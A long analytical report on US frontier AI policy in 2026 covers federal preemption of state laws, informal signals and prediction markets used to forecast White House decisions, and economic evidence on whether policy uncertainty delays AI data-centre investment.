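The outgoing Congress could still act before January. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December on a package that might include it. The chip-export restrictions that both parties' House leaders support look more likely to pass.

Any AI bill will almost certainly need Trump's signature, and he has little reason to sign one that protects stricter state laws, since he has spent a year trying to remove them. House Democrats have about as little reason to pass a federal ceiling that would override those laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that an industry representative, a Republican state legislator and EPIC's Butler all doubted at a 1 December panel that a comprehensive AI law would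 pass within a year.

### Would preemption reduce uncertainty?

Industry groups argue that companies can plan better around one national rule than around fifty state ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's assumptions. Few of the 131 laws concern frontier models, so the count supports the argument better for companies that sell AI products to hospitals, schools and employers than for frontier developers.

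A federal ceiling, which would bar states from passing stricter laws, would probably make a frontier developer's rules more predictable. If, hypothetically, ten states each had a 5% chance of passing a stricter frontier law in a given year and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Under a ceiling, the developer could ignore all ten and watch Congress. Changes would be rarer but potentially much larger, because a single state is likely to change one deadline or add one audit, whereas Congress could rewrite everything at once.

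Courts would also have to decide which state rules were preempted. The American Action Forum, a think tank, questioned where the June draft drew the line between developing a model and deploying it. A state rule about how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user concerns deployment, but a company might have to retrain the model to comply.

An executive order like 14365 increases uncertainty for developers, at least in the short term. Before Trump signed it, a developer in Colorado had to work out what the state's law required and when. Afterwards, it also had to guess whether a federal lawsuit would succeed, and it could not safely stop preparing while it waited. The order might eventually reduce uncertainty if a higher court ruled on one of the suits, because other states would then know what they were allowed to do.

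A federal floor would set minimum requirements and let states add to them. It would give developers less predictability than a ceiling, but it might better survive a change of president. If federal officials stopped enforcing the national law, the stricter state laws would still apply, and the money developers had spent complying with them would not be wasted.

Under a federal floor, someone would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". A state might require an annual audit of every frontier developer but allow 15 days for an incident report, where the federal limit is 72 hours. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or duty by duty, and the answer might depend on which method it used.

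At the December panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that companies wanted harmonised rules, not preemption "for its own sake". He pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do it. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, replied that states had acted because Congress had not. He wanted states to keep control of issues such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, but accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

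Fiefia also criticised a three-year preemption period, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI", although the sponsors had removed that limit from the bill in July. His objection applies even more strongly to a ban with no end date. Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts. Frontier developers could probably accept this approach because the three state laws are so similar, but they would still have to watch for a stricter law in a fourth state.

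## The informal signals used to forecast AI policy

An informal signal is evidence about future policy that is not itself law, such as an appointment, a leaked draft or a missed deadline. Analysts use these signals because official texts often appear too late to be useful. A developer that relied on official texts alone would have had no warning of the order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, or of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

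Whitford (2026) covered the 2 June signing in *Trump AI order with voluntary model review ends weeks of speculation*, written for MLex, a subscription service that sells early news of regulation. Speculation resumed ten days later, when Anthropic received the letter.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an action that wouldn't be worth taking for someone who didn't mean it. In the standard example, from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an employer can infer something about a graduate's ability from a degree, even if the graduate learned nothing useful, as long as less able people would find the degree too hard to get.

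Cheap talk, meaning statements that don't bind the speaker, can still be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that it can convey information when the speaker and listener want roughly the same thing, and that the message gets vaguer as their interests diverge. An official who wants developers to be ready for a new review has good reason to tell them when it starts, but one who is bargaining with them or with a rival official may not.

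The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a signal credible. It can spend money up front, for example by moving troops, or it can tie its own hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. The White House tied its hands when it sent invitations on 20 May 2026, because the leaders of five companies would notice if Trump failed to sign the order the next day. Trump cancelled anyway, probably because the embarrassment fell mostly on the staff who had sent the invitations. The reliability of a government's signal depends on how much the person making the decision would lose by backing out.

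The White House Accord of 29 September was a relatively weak signal of future policy. *Incumbent Advantage*, a sceptical newsletter article from AI Central, points out that the accord had no deadlines or named auditors and asked for controls that every signatory already had. The next day the FTC disclosed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for weeks, and that it planned to make their executives testify. The investigation probably gave developers better evidence of what officials would do next, because an investigation takes up staff and the agency has to either bring a case or visibly drop it.

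### Appointments, departures and access to the president

Appointments show which views will be represented in policy discussions. After the Accord, Trump set up a task force on AI and made the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson wants strict enforcement of existing law and has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. His appointment therefore makes lawsuits under existing statutes look more likely than a new licensing scheme, though it is little help in predicting when those lawsuits might come.

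Departures are harder to interpret, because people leave jobs for many reasons. David Sacks's exit as AI czar in March looked like a step towards tougher oversight, but he could still phone the president. He did so on the morning of 21 May, and the signing was called off. An official told reporters cited by Frazier and Rozenshtein that Sacks had phoned "unbeknownst to anybody". In July Chris Fall left CAISI after three months as its director. Lau and colleagues report that he had joined the talks about restoring Anthropic's models during that time. His departure could mean that CAISI was losing influence to the National Security Agency, or just that the job didn't suit him.

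Analysts also try to work out which group of advisers has the most influence with the president. Politico's anonymous sources described three camps, according to IAPP. Sacks favoured innovation with little oversight. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted tighter restrictions on frontier models that foreign adversaries could turn into weapons. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted companies to voluntarily show new models to the government first.

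This account of the three camps was accurate but of little use for predicting what would happen next. Within four months, each camp got something it liked. The June order gave Wiles and Bessent what they wanted, the export controls ten days later were much closer to Hegseth's position, and the September pledge was closest to Sacks's.

The most useful information about access also tends to come out late. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles worked with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to revive the cancelled order over Sacks's initial resistance. Senior aides persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework for AI indefinitely. A developer that had known this in the last week of May could have predicted the signing, but WIRED published its account after the order was signed.

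Pressure from outside the government is easier to see but seems to have mattered less. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement urged him to make testing compulsory, but days later he cancelled even the voluntary scheme.

### Leaks, speeches and consultations

A leaked draft shows that officials have written a policy and roughly what it would say, but not whether the president has read it. Lennett called the June order nearly identical to the draft that leaked in May, but the draft didn't help predict the order's date.

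The leaker's motives also matter, since some officials leak a plan to test reactions and others to mobilize its opponents. In July, Bloomberg reported on a possible independent regulator. Ten weeks later, Trump chose a pledge with no regulator to enforce it.

Summaries of leaks are less reliable than the leaks themselves. In late May the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that the White House was dropping a mandatory 90-day review in favour of voluntary sharing. The revised order would indeed be voluntary, but the leaked draft was voluntary too. A developer who relied on this account would have thought the policy had softened far more than it had.

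Speeches and posts are the easiest signals to produce, and their record in 2026 was mixed. Kevin Hassett's comparison with drug approval on 6 May was badly wrong about the order's content. But the same day he indicated that Trump might sign it within two weeks, according to Octagon AI, a company that analyses prediction markets, and staff did schedule the signing for 21 May. The White House had dismissed the first press reports as "speculation" and described an order that would add to voluntary information sharing. Its statement, which looked like a routine denial, described the June order better than Hassett did.

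On the day the order was signed, the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (Fortune, 2026). The statement accurately described the order, but it did not rule out action on individual models, and the Commerce Department acted on two of them ten days later.

Formal consultations mostly reveal what companies want. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* summarised the comments developers filed before the 2025 AI Action Plan. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and Trump took up that cause in December 2025. Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, including Nvidia's H20. The administration restricted the H20 a few weeks later, then reversed the decision within three months. The filings were a good guide to the subjects officials would take up, but little help in predicting their decisions.

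Agencies also publish the Unified Agenda, a list of the rules they plan to write, twice a year. It helps a company waiting for a rule, but it doesn't list executive orders, letters to single companies or voluntary pledges, and those mattered most to frontier developers in 2026.

Private consultation was more informative, because officials who send out a text for comment have usually finished most of it. On 1 July the Financial Times reported "advanced talks" about standards for new models, and on 27 July The Information reported that the White House had sent its draft framework to frontier developers. According to the White House, the framework was complete five days later.

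### Contracts, money and polls

Government contracts and test agreements require both sides to commit staff time and access, so they tend to be more reliable signals than speeches. Whitford (2026), writing on 6 May in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, identified them as the administration's means of influencing developers. CAISI had announced new test agreements with three developers the day before. These agreements gave CAISI no power to delay or block a model, and the June order followed the same voluntary approach.

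In hindsight, the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic in February was the best early warning that officials would take drastic action against a single developer that refused a request. Few people seem to have recognized it as one, perhaps because it looked like an argument between a supplier and a customer.

Campaign donations cost the donor money, so they are good evidence of what the donor wants, but they are weaker evidence of what the recipient will do. Trump's technology donors got much of the deregulation they wanted in 2025, but not the predictability that their industry was asking for by June 2026. A donor may also give to avoid losing access, and outsiders usually can't tell whether that is the reason.

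Polls are useful for predicting who will hold office. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House, and they were right to prepare. Polls were less useful for predicting the president's own decisions. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that his falling poll numbers might soon tempt him to try a populist line on AI. But in September, despite opposition from voters of both parties, he predicted that data centres would become "very popular", as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

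### Missed deadlines

A missed deadline can mean that officials have lost interest, disagree with each other, or are busy. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws required several documents by 11 March 2026. In late April, the website Aesop Academy (2026) reported that the FTC's guidance and the Commerce Department's review of "onerous" state laws were still missing. The FTC published a proposed statement in July, about four months late, so the missed deadline did not mean it had given up.

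The 1 August deadline for the review framework is the more instructive case because it isn't clear that the government missed it. The day passed without a public document. The news site Forkast called this a lapse and "a signal" that the government was not ready to govern the technology. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The White House had kept it private, although The Next Web noted that it was not classified.

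Forkast had mistaken secrecy for delay, but its complaint that nobody had defined a covered model was closer to the truth. According to Forlini, the companies that met officials on 4 August were still reviewing the framework. On 9 September, Axios reported that people familiar with the process still didn't know who would review a model, how to approach the government or how to define a covered model. One source said the government's definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean".

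### Which signals were right in 2026?

The table sorts the main signals by whether they pointed towards what happened next.

| Decision | Pointed the right way | Pointed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May: Trump cancels the signing | His long record of opposing AI regulation | Hassett's two-week hint, the invitations, Sacks's departure in March |
| 2 June: Trump signs a voluntary order | The leaked draft, the CAISI agreements, reports of a revision in late May | Trump's remarks on 21 May about protecting the lead over China |
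| 1 August: the framework is finished but not published | The "advanced talks", the draft sent to developers | Public silence on the day |
| 29 September: Trump opts for self-policing | His repeated promises not to limit AI | Developers' calls for binding rules, July's report of a new regulator |

Signals that required more commitment were not consistently more reliable than those that required little. The invitations were about as strong a signal as a White House can send, but they did not predict the outcome. Trump's statements were misleading in May and accurate in September, when he promised not to stifle AI a few hours before announcing the Accord.

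Companies also sent costly signals in September. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) recounts that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for slower development. OpenAI had also dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, and on 28 September it halted the launch of a new model over safety concerns. These signals were decent evidence of what the companies believed, or wanted people to think they believed, but they had no visible effect on what Trump was willing to sign.

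The leaked draft, the test agreements and even the White House's denial gave a fair idea of what the June order would contain, but developers had almost no public information from which to predict whether Trump would sign it on 21 May, on 2 June or never.

Predictions published beforehand are a fairer test of signals than sorting them after the event, when somebody can always find one that fitted. In mid-May, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton said on their podcast, *Hard Fork*, that the administration's relaxed attitude to AI "just did not survive contact with reality". Six days later, Trump cancelled the AI safety executive order. On 29 May, Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, an article for the law firm Jones Walker, observed that Roose and Newton had been wrong about which side would give way, and told readers that federal AI safety regulation was on "indefinite hold".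 Trump signed the order four days later.

Roose and Newton's view looked right when they gave it, wrong on 21 May, right again by mid-June and doubtful by October. Both they and Lee seem to have mistaken the latest event for a lasting change of direction.

Frazier and Rozenshtein were more careful, calling the administration's next step "anyone's guess". But they also described voluntary review as the ceiling of its policy on frontier AI, and 17 days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement. They did much better in the same article when they warned that, without an orderly process, the White House would answer the next threat with whatever it could put together quickly and would probably overreach.

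Some predictions came true. State of AI, an annual review of the field, predicted an executive order against state AI laws, which Trump signed in December 2025. Its related prediction about the Supreme Court is still open. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, told clients that joining the voluntary review might become the industry norm. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that Taft was right.

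### Combining several signals

Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating a probability as evidence comes in. The forecaster starts with the odds of an event, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event isn't.

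In this illustrative example, an analyst starts by thinking that there is a 60% chance that the president will sign an order on AI.

1. The starting odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.
2. A draft leaks. The analyst thinks a leak has a 60% chance of happening if a signing is coming and 20% if it isn't, a ratio of 3. The odds rise to 4.5 and the probability to 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or 82%.
3. A newspaper reports that a senior adviser opposes the order. The analyst thinks this half as likely if a signing is coming, so the odds fall to 2.25 and the probability to 69%.
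4. A second newspaper reports the same opposition, citing the same official. The official would have talked to both papers whether or not the president was going to sign, so the ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays at about 69%.

If the analyst had counted the second newspaper as new evidence and halved the odds again, the probability would have dropped to 53%. This mistake is easy to make. On 4 May 2026, for example, The New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review of new models, and Reuters and other outlets repeated the story, so a reader who saw it in four places still had only one independent report.

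Bayes' rule also defines cheap talk more precisely. If an official would say the same thing whatever the government was planning, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's forecast. A costly signal has a ratio further from 1.

The ratios are the weak point. Trump has signed too few orders on AI to estimate how often a leak comes before a signing. The steps may also overlap. If the adviser who opposes the order also leaked it, the leak and the opposition are partly the same event, so the analyst shouldn't multiply by both ratios as if they were independent.

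### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully confident wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose the analyst's 69% had been a forecast that Trump would sign the spring 2026 order by a given date. He had not signed it on 21 May, so a forecast for that date scores 0.69², or about 0.48, which is much worse than a coin toss. He had signed it by 4 June, so the same forecast with that deadline scores (1 − 0.69)², or about 0.10, which is good. Moving the deadline by two weeks accounts for the whole difference, since the analyst's evidence and forecast are the same in both cases.

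A single score is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. An average over many questions is meaningful, because luck with dates tends to cancel out. But there have been few major decisions on frontier AI, and most forecasters have published only one or two predictions about them.

### Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 18 cents therefore implies a probability of about 18%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts without any trading.

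On the evening of 4 May, Polymarket opened a market on whether Trump would order a federal review of AI model releases by 31 May. Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?* (2026), a page on a site that tracks such markets, shows a price of 18 cents the next day. By about 17 May the price was 12 cents, according to a copy of Polymarket's page of the same title. In total, 668 traders exchanged $169,000, according to another tracker, Struct, and the last of them bet on "No" at 99.9 cents.

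Traders put the chance of an order by the deadline at 12%. They were right to think it unlikely, but the order came two days after the deadline, on 2 June. A developer that had read 12% as the chance of an order in the near future would have been unprepared.

Kalshi offered a similar question with three deadlines. On 9 May, Octagon AI's *Will Trump order pre-release federal review of AI models?* (2026) recorded prices of 18% for an order before June, 38% before July and 55% before 2027. The 38% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.38 if the June order counts as a federal review and 0.14 if it doesn't.

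The last of the three prices had jumped from 37% to 66% on 5 May and dropped to 48% the next day. Octagon AI names CAISI's new test agreements as a reason for the rise and the main cause of the fall. Traders had put only about $2,500 into that contract since it opened, so a few small bets could explain both moves, though traders may also have changed their minds overnight about what the agreements meant.

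The table gives other prices from the platforms. They come from CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), Kalshi's news page, Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* and Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*.

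| Question | Platform | Probability | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 back by 22 June? | Polymarket | 59.5% on 15 June | $147,000 across three dates | No |
| Fable 5 back by 1 July? | Polymarket | 78.5% on 15 June | As above | Yes |
| Fable 5 back before 1 July? | Kalshi | 57% in mid-June | Not given | Access returned on about 1 July |
| AI regulation becomes law in 2026? | Kalshi | 32% in March, 17% on 3 June | $7,100 by 3 June | Open, no frontier AI statute by early December |
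| Federal preemption law by 3 January 2027? | Manifold | 38% in November 2025, 24% in March 2026 | 6 traders, then 13 | Open, none by early December |
| AI safety statute or executive order in 2026? | Metaculus | 21% in late July | 820 forecasters | Open |

Forecasts of when Fable 5 would return have a mixed record. Polymarket's traders expected the model back too early, and their prices of 15 June score 0.35 for the first date and 0.05 for the second. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) did better on 20 June, when it gave a median date of 2 July and a 90% chance of restoration by 28 August. It relied on informal signals. Officials had conceded that no model could be entirely jailbreak-proof, and Trump had said on 19 June that Anthropic "behaved very responsibly". Politico had reported on 18 June that a resolution was still "a ways off", but FutureSearch was right to give more weight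 to Trump's remark. This is only one forecast, though, and its wide range shows how unsure the company was.

The platforms' estimates of the chance of a new federal law have been sensibly low. They fell during the year, and Congress has not passed one.

### Thin markets and disputed wording

Many of these markets were too small for their prices to mean much. According to ClearMarket, traders put $31 into the question about AI regulation on 3 June. Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by July 31?* shows a 59% probability based on $523.85 of total trading. Anyone could have changed that probability by betting a few hundred dollars. Small markets also give well-informed people little reason to take part, since a lobbyist who knew the answer could have won very little.

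Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* (2026) shows how erratic a thin market can be. The price was 18 cents on 31 May, 94 cents on 2 June and 60 cents on 4 June. Total trading up to 4 June was $62,100, of which $61,100 came in the last 24 hours, so only about $1,000 had been traded when the price reached 94 cents.

The price on Polymarket fell after Trump signed the order, reaching 27% by mid-June on $137,000 of trading, according to *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by...?* (2026). Polymarket's rules required "a federal process for reviewing or approving the public release" of new models, but the June order set up a voluntary process that gives officials no power to approve anything. By then, traders were presumably betting on how Polymarket would read its own rules rather than forecasting policy.

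Other questions have the same problem. Kalshi's contract on AI regulation pays out only if a law restricts products that use language models, for example by limiting how companies train them or what customers may do with them. A law that mainly required safety reports and audits, as much of the FRONTIER Act would, might not count. Manifold's question on preemption excludes executive orders and any federal law that displaces state laws only by implication. Metaculus lists the "watered down" June order as a reason to think its event less likely, so its users evidently don't think the order met the definition. A trader who bet on Fable 5 returning "by" 1 July had a day longer than one who bet on "before" 1 July, which could matter because Anthropic restored access at almost exactly that point.

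Such disputes also occur in bigger markets. The Defiant reported that Trump's 2025 order for a national bitcoin reserve did not settle Polymarket's question on the subject, because the rules did not count confiscated bitcoin. In June 2026 traders disagreed about whether an agreement with Iran was "permanent", with $120 million at stake, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*. Polymarket settles such disputes by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token.

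The markets also seldom cover what a developer most needs to know. The closest market is probably Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another Anthropic AI model in 2026?*, which stood at 31% in early July on $10,400 of trading. Even if that price was right, OpenAI and Google could have learned little from it about their own models.

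## Whether uncertain policy delays investment

A company that cannot predict the rules has a reason to postpone a large investment that it cannot undo. Economists who have studied thousands of ordinary companies usually find that uncertainty lowers investment by roughly 5 to 10%. Yet the four largest builders of AI data centres spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend over $700 billion in 2026, while US AI policy kept changing direction.

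Both findings can be true. A 10% reduction would be very hard to detect in spending that grows by three-quarters in a year. A company also gains little by waiting if rivals will take its customers in the meantime, or if it can't tell when officials will settle the rules.

### The option value of waiting

The option value of waiting is what a company gains by postponing an irreversible investment until it knows more. Ben Bernanke analysed it in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a 1980 working paper published as a journal article in 1983. His argument applies when a company cannot recover its money after building, expects to learn useful information over time, and can postpone its decision.

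Under Bernanke's rule, such a company should invest now only if it would lose more by waiting than it would expect to lose by investing too early. That expected loss is the chance that the next news will make it regret investing, multiplied by the average size of the regret. Even a company with no dislike of risk would sometimes wait under this rule.

Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the idea into a general theory of investment, usually called real options because the right to build something resembles a financial option to buy a share. They stressed that waiting can give a company better information but never complete information. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), McDonald and Siegel ran simulations with what they considered reasonable values and found that a company should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Under this rule, a company would postpone a project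 with an expected profit of 50%.

### A project that costs 100

Suppose a data centre costs 100. In a year the government will announce a rule that will make the data centre worth either 120 or 100, with equal odds. ("Worth" means the value of all its future profits on the day the company builds it.) The average is 110, so building now gives an expected profit of 10.

If the company waits, it will make 20 after good news and nothing after bad news, which is also 10 on average. But it gets that profit a year later. At a discount rate of 10%, the profit is worth only 10 ÷ 1.1 = 9.1 today, so the company should build now.

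Now suppose the rule has a larger effect, and the data centre will be worth either 150 or 70. The average is still 110, so building now still gives an expected profit of 10. But a company that waits can choose not to build if the rule is unfavourable. It makes 50 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 25, which is worth 25 ÷ 1.1 = 22.7 today. That is more than 10, so the company should wait.

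Bernanke's rule gives the same answers. In both cases, waiting a year delays an expected profit of 10, which lowers its present value by about 0.9. In the first case, the company has no loss to avoid by waiting. In the second, waiting gives it an even chance of avoiding a loss of 30, which is worth 13.6 today, so the net gain is 12.7, the difference between 22.7 and 10.

Rivals can make building now better than waiting. Building now yields 10 on average, given an even chance of gaining 50 or losing 30. If rivals take 28 of the good outcome during a year's delay, waiting also yields 10, which is half of (50 − 28) ÷ 1.1. If they take more, the company should build now. The timing of the announcement also matters more when there are rivals. If they take 10 of the good outcome for every year of delay, waiting two years for the announcement yields 12.4, which is still better than building now,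 but waiting three years yields only 7.5.

| Worth of the data centre | When the rule comes | What rivals take from the good outcome | Profit from building now | Profit from waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 or 100 | In one year | Nothing | 10 | 9.1 | Build |
| 150 or 70 | In one year | Nothing | 10 | 22.7 | Wait |
| 150 or 70 | In one year | 30 | 10 | 9.1 | Build |
| 150 or 70 | In three years | 30 (10 a year) | 10 | 7.5 | Build |

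The average value, before any loss to rivals, is 110 in every row. The expected rule is therefore equally strict throughout, and the company that waits does so only because of uncertainty. Strictness alone can also prevent investment. If the government promised a rule that would make the data centre worth 95, the company would face no uncertainty but would never build.

Only the possibility of bad news gives a company a reason to wait. If the good outcome were 200 instead of 150, waiting would still let the company avoid a loss of 30, but the delay would cost it more. A developer unsure whether it will get a generous subsidy or a very generous one has no reason to wait.

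### What economists have measured

Elections are a good test of whether uncertainty delays investment because everyone knows roughly when the uncertainty will end. In *Political uncertainty and corporate investment cycles* (2012), Julio and Yook found that companies invest 4.8% less in national election years than in other years, after allowing for economic conditions and each company's growth opportunities. The Cato Institute (2011), a libertarian think tank, notes that Julio and Yook studied listed companies in 48 countries from 1980 to 2005, and that the fall was larger when investors saw the sitting government as friendly to markets. The larger fall suggests that companies may invest less partly because they expect stricter policy, and not only because they can't tell what policy to expect.

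Elections for US governors allow a tighter comparison, since companies in different states face the same national economy but vote in different years. Jens's *Political Uncertainty and Investment* found that investment falls by 5% before these elections, and by up to 15% among the companies most exposed to politics. Close elections should create the most uncertainty, but they also tend to happen in bad economic times, which could bias the estimate. Jens therefore predicted which elections would be close using term limits, which force some governors out regardless of the economy. With this correction, the estimated effect of a close election more than doubled.

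In *The cost of political uncertainty* (Tulane University, 2016), Jens found that companies usually make up most, but not all, of the shortfall in investment in the quarters after a vote. The theory predicts this pattern if companies wait for the outcome and then act on it.

Much of US AI policy has changed between elections, so studies that track uncertainty month by month are more relevant. In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, Gulen and Ion (2016) compared the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, which is based mainly on newspaper articles, with investment by American companies. Their data covered 10,278 companies from 1987 to 2013 (Szudejko, 2016, *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)*). When the index doubled, investment rates fell by about 8.7% on average, and the effect could last up to eight quarters. The effect was stronger among companies whose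 investments were harder to reverse, as Bernanke's argument implies, and among those that depended on government spending.

The index nearly tripled in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when investment fell by 32%. Gulen and Ion attribute roughly a third of that fall to policy uncertainty. The estimate is uncertain because a collapsing economy makes companies invest less and also makes governments improvise, but the relationship held when Gulen and Ion applied many controls for general economic uncertainty. *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Karolyi's editorial for the journal that published the study, adds that disputes over the federal debt ceiling and the budget contributed to the relationship, as well as elections.

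Baker and colleagues, who created the index, dealt with the problem by comparing companies in the same quarter, so that all of them faced the same economy. Some companies sell far more to the federal government than others. Makers of guided missiles and space vehicles get 78% of their revenue from it, while most industries get very little. If policy uncertainty makes companies cut back, those that depend on the government should cut back more when the index rises.

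When policy uncertainty rose, companies that sold more of their output to the government cut investment more, in a sample of more than 21,000 listed companies from 1985 to 2012. For a company that sells a quarter of its output to the government, the rise in an index of policy uncertainty between 2006 and 2012 implied a fall of 0.68 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate, compared with a median rate of 4.2%. Their sales did not change significantly. Uncertainty should have little immediate effect on sales, since a company can keep using its existing factories while it postpones new ones.

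These companies were mostly worried about losing a customer, while frontier developers worry more about rules. Baker and colleagues also estimated the effect of uncertainty about particular kinds of policy. By their figures, a doubling of uncertainty about health care policy goes with a fall of about 0.8 percentage points in health care companies' investment rate. For financial companies and uncertainty about financial regulation, the fall is only about 0.14 points. Financial companies sell almost nothing to the government, so their estimate is probably the closest comparison with AI regulation. The effect is small, though banks may not be a good guide to companies that build data centres.

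### When uncertainty speeds investment up

Uncertain policy can also make companies invest sooner. Hassett and Metcalf argued in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (1994) that tax policy differs from prices, which move a little every day. Tax rates stay the same for years and then jump. In their model, uncertainty about prices delays investment and uncertainty about taxes brings it forward. A company that can claim a tax credit today, but may lose it next year, has good reason to build while the credit lasts. (The first economist is Kevin Hassett, who as a White House official in May 2026 compared the review of AI models with the approval of drugs.)

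In *Wait and See*, Stokey (2016) reached the opposite conclusion about a single upcoming tax change. Companies that don't know what the new tax will be always delay investment if the change is likely enough to come soon.

The effect of uncertain policy on investment depends largely on whether a company can lock in today's terms by acting now. It can do this with a tax credit and usually with a building permit, but not with a rule on selling AI models, because finishing a data centre in 2026 gives a developer no right to release a model in 2028. Uncertainty about permits and tax breaks should therefore speed up developers' investment, while uncertainty about model rules should slow it, if it has any effect.

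Competition also weakens the case for waiting. Grenadier (2002) showed that companies competing for the same customers lose most of the value of waiting and invest at much lower expected profits than a company without competitors would accept. Mason and Weeds found that greater uncertainty can make the leader invest earlier when each company fears that another will invest first. Kulatilaka and Perotti offer a possible reason in *Strategic Growth Options* (1998). If investing early captures a larger share of a future market, greater uncertainty can make it more attractive, because the market may turn out to be very large and the early investor would be best placed to profit.

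Competition can delay investment as well as speed it up. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two companies competing for one patent. In some cases, one moves early to get ahead. In others, both wait longer than a single company would, because each fears that moving first would start an expensive race.

Competition also gives companies less protection from a rule that applies to the whole industry. After good news about the rule, new competitors enter and push profits down, but after bad news each existing company bears its own losses. So a company in a competitive industry still needs a higher expected profit before it builds under an uncertain rule, even though it can't wait long.

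### Spending on AI since 2025

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on data centres, chips and other capital goods in 2025, by the count of the technology site Tom's Hardware. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the companies' forecasts for 2026, in billions of dollars:

| | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
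| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The companies raised their forecasts most between January and July, a period that included the cancelled signing in May and the export controls on Anthropic in June. Excluding Microsoft, whose January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate, the total still rose by about 10%. Microsoft made the only cut, in October, and Fitzgerald attributes it to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

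Spending did not dip before the midterm elections either. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. This is a weak test, because the presidency was not on the ballot in November and the president had made most of the decisions that developers complained about.

The figures don't show that uncertainty has no effect on AI investment. The Economic Policy Uncertainty index was more than twice its long-run average in early 2026. If Gulen and Ion's estimate held for these four companies, a doubling of the index would have cut their planned spending by 8.7%, from about $800 billion to about $730 billion. Spending would still have grown by 78% over 2025, so the reduction would not be visible in the total.

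The four companies also have somewhat less to fear than some frontier developers. Google and Meta train their own advanced models, but Amazon and Microsoft rent much of their computing power to customers, including frontier developers. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, a cloud company with spare capacity could still have rented it to another customer. An order against one developer's model is therefore a partly reversible problem for the owner of a data centre, but the developer has already paid to train the model and has no other use for it.

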